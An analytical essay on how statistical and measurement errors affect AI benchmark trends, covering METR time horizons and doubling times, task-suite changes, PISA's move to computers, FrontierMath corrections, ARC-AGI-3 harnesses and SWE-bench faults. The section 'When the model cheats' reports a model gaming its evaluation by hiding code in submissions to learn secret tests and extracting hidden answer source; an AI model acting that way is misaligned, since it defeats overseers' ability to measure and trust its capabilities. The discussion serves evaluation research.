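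In METR's January note, the author concedes much of the criticism. He writes that the number of tasks was originally fine but is becoming a problem, because the suite lacks tasks longer than two hours. Opus 4.5's "true" horizon, he says, could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. He also points out that developers can train models on any automatically graded task, so a test that doesn't overstate real-world performance has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. He defends the study on the grounds that it was meant to measure the long-run trend, over which horizons grew by several orders of magnitude, rather than the exact horizon of any one model. That is a fair defence of the original trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the latest model has really doubled the record.

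A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without 34 of its 228 tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, because their descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, compared with 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Since Opus 4.6 is also generally strong at optimisation problems like these, METR suspects that the drop only reflects noise in the estimate. The value of 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside the published interval, as expected, because the bootstrap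 also varies the choice of tasks.

### The shape of the curve

The private-task test was part of a longer METR note about modelling choices, most of which the bootstrap holds fixed. METR wrote the note after finding a mistake in its calculation. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow makes strong models' horizons too long. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks. A curve through that point reaches 50% at 9 hours if its slope is 1, and at almost 16 hours if its slope is 0.8. Weak models have most of their data on the other side of the 50% point, so their horizons came out too short. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The bootstrap had not revealed this error because every refit used the same penalty.

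Even without the penalty, the logistic curve fits the results on very short tasks badly. It predicts almost certain success, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve gives a failure a probability of one in a thousand, a single such failure greatly lowers the likelihood. Only a shallower slope can reduce this effect, and that slope then applies to long tasks too.

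METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Part of the original 12-hour estimate therefore comes from the model's failures on easy tasks.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One gives all models the same slope. Another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, which leaves at least a 0.5% chance of failure on even the easiest task. Others use S-curves of a different shape, minimise squared errors (which penalises a surprising failure less), or smooth the success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the results from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The results for most models varied less. For recent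 models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared methods by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The common slope did best on both measures of error, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the official value.

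All of METR's versions assume that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. He fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to convert human time into difficulty for AI, using 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. His method predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

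The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a small error in a model's measured ability can move its horizon a long way within the flat range. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is in that range, so its uncertainty may be wider than METR's interval.

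### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's length as exact. To check these lengths, METR compared different people's times for the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with times measured later. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the noise, but most long tasks have no measured times to average.

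Errors in task lengths can bias a model's time horizon upward. Some tasks look long only because their lengths were overestimated, so the tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many overestimates. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for longer work than it has done. METR first checked this by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated lengths can't explain the high values.

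The other check used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the noise in the recorded lengths can't be removed, METR added more, creating 200 datasets at each of several noise levels. It recalculated the horizons, fitted a trend to the results and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain would raise the horizon by 57%. Dividing the official value of 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives a corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is very uncertain. The effect of the added noise ranged from nothing to a 150% rise, so METR can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the added noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

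The corrections for noise and for the shape of the curve overlap, so their effects can't be added together. Correcting for noise lowers the standard curve's estimate by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but lowers the common-slope version's by only 6%, to a similar 7 hours 51 minutes. With private tasks only, the corrected estimates are 5 hours 20 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, respectively.

METR points out that reasonable alternative methods generally give estimates inside the published intervals, but most of them shift recent models' 50% horizons in the same direction. The intervals don't account for this shift, because they show only how much an estimate would vary with other tasks if the rest of the method is right. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 should be 8 hours instead of 12, its interval should move down too, and the lower end would probably be below 5 hours.

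The task lengths also depend on how METR averages human times and treats failed attempts. According to METR's January note, using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would increase the average human times by about 25%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study, 286 succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so counting the failures would increase the recorded lengths and the horizons.

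The choice of people to time matters more. Kwa and colleagues also timed work on METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. An "eight-hour task" could be an hour's work for someone who knows the project. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people in METR's own circles. METR says its times probably overestimate how long experts need, because its contractors know less about the task than a professional who does similar work every day. If the times for all tasks are too long by the same factor, all horizons are too long by that factor, and redrawing the tasks won't reveal the error.

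### When the model cheats

A pass is also less clear-cut than the formula suggests, because an AI model can sometimes pass without solving the task. METR (2026) saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

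METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard them | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | – |

The differences are so large because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that normally show where a model's success rate falls. The curve falls within the suite's range of task lengths if those attempts are counted as failures, but counting them as successes means it hardly falls at all and puts the 50% point far beyond the longest task. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of these tasks, and the interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

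Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what Sol can do, because the attempt doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits Sol for skill at exploiting the test. Discarding the attempts would work if Sol cheated at random, but it may well cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

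The published interval of 5 to 40 hours assumes that the usual rule is right. More tasks would narrow that interval but would not settle which rule to use, and the choice changes Sol's horizon more than 20-fold. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. Because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, that result is not independent evidence for the trend.

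### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. This figure is third-hand and needs some caution. If it means about 40 hours, it is longer than any task in version 1.1, so it depends on the new tasks and on how well METR knows their lengths. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. If researchers estimated most of these lengths, as they did for the longest tasks in version 1.1, errors in human times could matter even more than they did for Opus 4.6.

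A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR's January note estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The November update included work that requires judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve through these two results reaches 50% at a little over two hours. OpenAI used different tasks, agents and scoring, so this does not contradict a horizon of a work week on METR's suite. But a work week is almost 20 times as long, a much larger gap than METR's bootstrap intervals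 usually allow for.

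## How errors in time horizons carry into the doubling time

The uncertainty of a single time horizon is a poor guide to the uncertainty of the trend. If an error makes every horizon three times too long, the doubling time does not change, but an error that affects only the newest models can change it by weeks.

### Fitting the line

METR takes the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and fits a straight line against release date by least squares:

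log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

With logarithms to base 2, an increase of 1 is one doubling, so the slope b is the number of doublings per year and the doubling time is 1/b years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the original study, reports a slope of about 1.76 doublings a year for 2019 to 2025. This corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days (365/1.76), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

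Because the doubling time is the inverse of the slope, underestimating the slope changes the doubling time more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the slope is 2 doublings a year, give or take 0.5, the doubling time is 183 days, with a range of 146 to 243.

Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the level of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues start from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. At that pace, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice as long.

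### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

If each model's log-horizon has an error e, the error in the slope is

error in b = Σ(x − x̄)e / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a model's release date and x̄ is the average release date. The differences x − x̄ add up to zero, so if e is the same for every model, the numerator is zero too. The doubling time is therefore still right if METR's contractors take three times as long on every task as an expert would.

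Errors in time horizons that grow or shrink along the trend line don't cancel out in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Its makers had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who knows the code. For tasks in the "under 15 minutes" group, these estimates correspond to about 4 minutes, but METR's contractors needed about 33 minutes on the four tasks they tried. The estimates were about right for two tasks from the group of one to four hours.

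The short tasks therefore looked about eight times too short, which mainly lowered the horizons of weak models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had an estimated horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes compared with 39. Between these two models, released about 13 months apart, the horizon doubled 5.4 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2 times on METR's tasks, which gives doubling times of roughly 73 and 180 days.

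Training can also steepen the trend line. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* raises the concern that developers may have trained for the publicly known task topics, which would have lengthened the horizons of the 2025 models but not those of earlier ones.

Most of the corrections to single horizons in the previous section also flatten the trend line. Removing the penalty on steep curves, using other curve shapes and allowing for noise in the task lengths all shorten the strongest models' horizons the most, so each correction makes the doubling time longer.

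### What a joint resampling would add

All models attempt the same tasks, so the errors in their horizons are correlated. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than its horizon predicts. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models. The researchers conclude that the trend's slope is therefore more certain than any single horizon.

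That is true if all the models share the error. But GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take a few minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6's depends mostly on tasks that take many hours. A few unusually easy ten-hour tasks would raise the horizons of all the strongest models but leave GPT-4's almost unchanged.

Suppose three models come out in one year and three more two years later, with horizons that are six doublings longer on average. Each horizon has a standard error of half a doubling, which is close to METR's usual factor of two in each direction. The uncertainty of the doubling time then depends on how the errors are related:

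| Correlation between the models' errors | Standard error of the gain (doublings) | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.41 | 107–140 days |
| 0.8 between all six models | 0.18 | 115–129 days |
| 0.8 within each group of three, none between groups | 0.66 | 100–155 days |

According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the bootstrap for single horizons runs separately for each model. Combining those intervals as if they were independent gives a doubling time of 107 to 140 days in this example, whatever the real correlations are.

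A joint bootstrap would draw one list of task families and tasks, apply it to every model, refit all the horizons and then fit the line. Over many repetitions, the spread of slopes would reflect the real correlations between the models' horizon errors, without any new test runs. The interval might become narrower or wider. Kwa and colleagues calculated their interval of 166 to 240 days from 10,000 draws of families, tasks and attempts, but they don't say whether all the models shared each draw.

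### An example with two models

In January 2026, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes. In March it put Claude Opus 4.6's at 11 hours 59 minutes. The models came out 346 days apart, so the doubling time between them is

346 / log₂(719 / 60) = 346 / 3.58 = 97 days

The correction for noisy task lengths reduces the later horizon by more than a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The gain falls to 2.93 doublings, and the doubling time rises by 22% to 118 days.

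METR estimated Sonnet's 60-minute horizon before it fixed the fitting mistake in March, so the method differs slightly from the one used for Opus 4.6. If the fix lowered Sonnet's horizon by 10%, the doubling time would fall from 97 to 93 days. The choice of tasks matters far more. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end gives a doubling time of 149 days and the high end gives 57.

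The same errors affect the doubling time less when it is measured over a longer period. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and Opus 4.6's is about 14 doublings longer. The noise correction removes 0.65 of a doubling, which changes the doubling time over those seven years by about 5%.

Comparisons over a few months are still popular. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) mentions that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original study, or one doubling every 106 days. Its author also warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

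### The change of task suite

METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and ran some models on both versions. These shared models are the series' closest equivalent to PISA's common items, and their results show how much a new set of tasks can change the trend.

The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53 by changing the task, its human time or both. Only 102 tasks stayed exactly as they were. METR also moved to different software for running the tests. Its comparison gives both values for seven of the models it re-estimated:

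| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change in doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.1 |

The average change in time horizon is close to zero, so the new suite isn't simply easier or harder. But the estimates fell for both old models and rose for all five newer ones. A line fitted to the seven changes by release date rises by about 0.55 doublings a year. That accounts for nearly all the difference between METR's two fits for models since 2023, which rose from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days.

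METR tried to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. o3's horizon dropped from 94 to 78 minutes with the new software, then rose to 121 with the new tasks. The software change alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon by a third and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by a third. On the new suite, the three models METR compared scored almost the same with either software. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. That seems fair for the trend, but less certain for any one model.

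The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, and the new horizon for GPT-4's November version is outside its old interval of 4 to 16 minutes. These intervals describe how much the estimates would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept most of the old tasks, so the changes should have been smaller than the intervals suggest. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The old intervals don't account for such a shift because they were computed by bootstrapping the old suite.

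### The choice of starting date

METR's January fits give three quite different doubling times, depending on the first year they include:

| Models released since | First suite | Version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

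All of these figures predate the March fix, so the newer ones are probably a little too short. METR did not publish intervals for the fits since 2024.

Measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 makes the growth rate 2.2 times as high. Changing the suite raised the rate by about a quarter in the two shorter windows, so the starting date affects it more than the link between the suites does.

The long fit hardly changed when the task suite changed, but this is weak evidence of a good link because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both fits. These three models strongly influence the slope because their release dates are far from the average. Reusing their values is probably reasonable, since those values depend mainly on tasks of a few seconds and all the added tasks came from the collection of longer ones. METR reports that the points now follow a straight line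 slightly less closely.

A short window is also much more sensitive to an error in a single model's horizon. Suppose a company releases a record-setting model every three months, and the first horizon in the series is estimated at half its true value. This error raises the slope by 0.27 doublings a year in a two-year window, but by only 0.03 in a seven-year window.

In their early work, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about six months from nine models from 2023 and 2024, but about three months from the 2024 models alone. They didn't trust either result for forecasting, so they created the very short tasks to measure older models too.

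*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, says version 1.1 confirms the faster trend since 2024, which was previously based on six models, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. "Confirms" is too strong, because the new fit reuses most of the old tasks and many of the same models. People also chose 2024 as the starting point because growth looked faster from then on, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that choice.

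### Exponential growth or something faster

A doubling time describes the whole trend only if growth is exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, tests whether growth is exponential using a Bayesian version of item response theory (IRT). It allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and finds that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

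The post's statistical model estimates the AI models' abilities and the trend together, so uncertainty about the horizons carries into the slope. Assuming exponential growth, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That doubling time is about 131 days, the same as METR's value since 2023. According to the post, the interval is somewhat too narrow because the statistical model treats the human times as exact.

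The reanalysis then compares exponential growth with two accelerating curves (a quadratic and a power law) and with an S-curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well and predict left-out results about equally well. Their forecasts differ widely:

| Growth of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
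| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The intervals in each row are conditional on that row's curve being the right one, so none of them includes uncertainty about the curve's shape.

In a reply, METR's side objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023, and guessed that exponential growth or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full series best. After the reanalysis added the older data, the four curves still fitted about equally well. No single smooth curve matched a visible kink in the series well.

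METR justifies the exponential by showing that linear growth in the time horizon and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, both fit badly. It rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway. These are good reasons to use the simplest curve that fits, but they don't rule out a mild acceleration or a slowdown that hasn't begun.

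The time scale is another source of error. If the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes in Fithian's spline is real, the tasks could cause part of a bend in the horizon curve even if the models' ability grew steadily.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The same reanalysis claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. It argues that METR reports the "typical" horizon, which applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, while users need the "marginal" horizon, which applies to a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because a few very hard tasks pull the success rate down.

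Those replying from METR's side accepted the distinction but said that METR's method is closer to the marginal horizon. Suppose a model passes 95% of attempts at the easier half of one-hour tasks and 45% at the harder half. METR fits its curve to all of these tasks, so at one hour the curve should pass near the average of 70%. The variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower, which already shortens the 80% horizon. The post's author conceded that METR doesn't calculate the typical horizon but didn't agree that it calculates the marginal one.

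The reanalysis estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model using the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which its author found plausible. The factor of ten therefore looks exaggerated, but the 80% level is still poorly known, since two careful models differ this much.

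The disagreement has much less effect on the slope, because it shifts all the horizons in the same direction. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. The level still affects dates, however. If growth is exponential, moving from the typical to the marginal definition delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

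### Other methods and other kinds of task

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces METR's S-curve with a fit that assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. For 18 frontier models, it finds that the 80% horizon doubles every 111 to 121 days. A measure based on the whole success curve doubles about every 130 days. These results agree well with METR's four-month doubling time, but the paper reuses METR's tasks and human times, so it tests only the choice of curve.

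METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* varies the tasks instead, applying a similar method to other benchmarks with data up to 2025. On software, mathematics and science benchmarks, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer or browser, horizons were far shorter but grew at a similar pace. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

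The rates of progress for individual domains are rough. For several benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. It could check this assumption against detailed data on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The assumed slope was too shallow there, which made progress look too fast.

The human times are often guesses as well. For Mock AIME, the mathematics contest with a doubling time of about three months, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then increased the times for questions that contestants often get wrong, using estimated success rates from 98% down to 10%. If it did this by dividing each time by the success rate, the adjustment accounts for more than half of the doublings in time between the easiest and hardest questions, and the measured growth would be less than half as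 fast without it.

METR also warns that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect AI to improve soon. The comparison makes it unlikely that rapid growth is limited to METR's tasks, but it can't show that growth is as fast in work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

### Sign, size and shape

Measurement error can't plausibly explain the rise in time horizons on this kind of task. Even if the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon were ten times too high, correcting it would remove only 3.3 of the 14 doublings since GPT-2.

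The rate of growth is less certain. For models since 2023, the published interval of 107 to 161 days is a reasonable starting point for the doubling time, and the independent reanalysis falls within it. Correcting for known biases would lengthen this somewhat. For example, the horizon doubled 6.5 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, so cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% would lengthen the doubling time by 9%. A range of three and a half to six months is therefore defensible for this period, and it includes the four months that Newsroom America reported in November 2026. The 89-day estimate since 2024 is much less certain because it comes from a short window with few models and has no published interval.

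The shape of the trend is its least certain feature. The data rule out growth by a constant number of minutes per year, but they can't distinguish a steady exponential from a mild acceleration. Choosing one over the other shifts the central forecast for reaching a one-month horizon by up to ten months, and for a 125-year horizon by more than two and a half years.

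## Changes in tests, scoring and scale that resampling cannot detect

A bootstrap can't detect an error that affects all the observed results, such as the penalty that made METR's curves too shallow. If a faulty answer key adds 5 percentage points to every score, it also adds 5 points to the average of every redrawn sample, and the spread of those averages stays the same. Measuring such a shift takes extra data, usually from an experiment that gives both versions of the test to the same or equivalent test-takers.

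### PISA's move to computers

Germany's average PISA science score fell from 524 in 2012 to 509 in 2015, and the OECD average fell by 8 points. Most countries switched from paper to computers between the two tests. Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020), in *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, estimated how much of Germany's fall came from the switch.

In spring 2014, a trial in 39 German schools randomly assigned 517 pupils to answer questions on paper and 506 to answer the same questions on computers. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been about equally able. The pupils on computers scored lower by 0.23 standard deviations in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading, although the difference in reading could be due to chance.

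In science, this equals about 20 PISA points, more than the whole fall. The researchers linked the earlier rounds to the paper half of the trial and the 2015 round to the computer half. The change from 2012 to 2015 was then +4 to +7 points, depending on the linking method. Nine analyses that left out the trial gave falls of 10 to 21 points.

In those nine analyses, a jackknife over groups of questions estimated the error from the choice of questions at 5 to 6 points. It could not have revealed a 20-point shift because, whichever questions it left out, the 2015 pupils had answered all the others on a computer.

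The OECD had tried to correct for the change. It pooled the trial data from all countries, looked for questions that were equally hard in both modes, and used those for the link. In Germany, even these questions were harder on computers, by 0.17 standard deviations in science. One possible reason is that the OECD accepted a question if the difference between modes was not statistically significant, which could leave many small differences in the same direction. It also assumed that the switch had the same effect in every country.

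The corrected German trend is imprecise because only about 110 pupils answered each science, mathematics or reading question in each mode. In one version, the change is +6 points with a standard error of 8.3 (95% interval −10 to +22). Robitzsch and colleagues also note that many countries ran the trial mainly to check procedures, and that the mode effect could have been smaller in the real assessment. The switch of mode could account for the whole fall in science, but a real decline of several points is still possible.

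A correction can also go out of date. Suppose taking the test on a computer lowered pupils' scores by 15 points in 2015 but had no effect nine years later, because pupils had got used to computers. If PISA keeps adding 15 points, its trend will show a 15-point gain, although pupils would have scored the same on paper throughout. Repeating the experiment later would show that the correction was no longer needed.

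AI researchers can improve on random groups by giving the same model both versions of a test, because no memory of the first carries over to the second. They have to run the comparison while the old models are still available.

### Corrected questions

FrontierMath shows how large a correction can be. Epoch AI initially concluded that about 1 in 20 questions had errors, after mathematicians rechecked a random sample. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page puts the final figure at 42%. Of the 350 original problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

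Rechecking more problems in the first round would have narrowed the interval around 5%, but it would not have brought the estimate closer to 42% if the reviewers were overlooking most of the errors.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. With 48 private problems, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 49%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, gives the same model's score on the corrected version as 72.5%, which is far outside that interval.

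The corrections probably don't explain all of this rise. A score of 35.4% means 17 correct out of 48. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which leaves 41 private ones. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem before and solved every corrected one afterwards, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Some of the difference must come from running the model again, through chance or different settings.

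Wrong answer keys also distort a trend. They barely lower the score of a model that solves 5% of the problems, but they cap the scores of the strongest models. If all 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4 were impossible to pass, no model could score more than 62%, and progress would seem to slow as models approached that level. Digital Applied reports that after the correction, scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

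If an index kept old scores for old models and used corrected scores for new ones, the jump would appear as progress. GPT-5.5's rise equals 1.6 logits. If this benchmark were the only evidence, that would be about 10 ECI points at a slope of 0.15, or nine months of progress at Epoch's September rate.

To measure the shift, evaluators should run several weak, middling and strong models on both versions with the same settings. The 203 problems that Epoch left unchanged would serve as a control. If a model's score on those problems also shifts, something other than the corrections has changed.

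### Test conditions

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents tasks and manages the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

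| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The score difference between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points, so no single correction would convert scores from one harness to the other.

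Mixing the harnesses greatly exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gain from Sol to Astra is 3.0 logits when both use the Standard harness and 9.4 logits in the mixed comparison.

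Sol's score was sensitive to the harness too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score.

Both harnesses are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Schools face a similar choice between paper and computer tests. A fixed format makes comparisons easier, but it may stop matching how people work. ARC Prize now plans to report both results, labelled by harness. To measure a trend, evaluators would also need to run older models in both harnesses, because the Provider Adapter may help some models more than others.

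Differences in conditions also affect ordinary question-and-answer tests. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes the gap to evaluation settings. More runs would have made the 55% estimate more precise, but they would not have revealed the reason for the 10-point gap.

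### Leaked and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these 138 tasks.

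They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Some tests accept only one way of fixing the bug. In one task, the tests look for a function with a specific name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description does not ask for.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them could be solved from the description, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this ceiling may explain part of the slowdown. The audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the other 362 may contain more faults.

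Leaks push scores in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI probed three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

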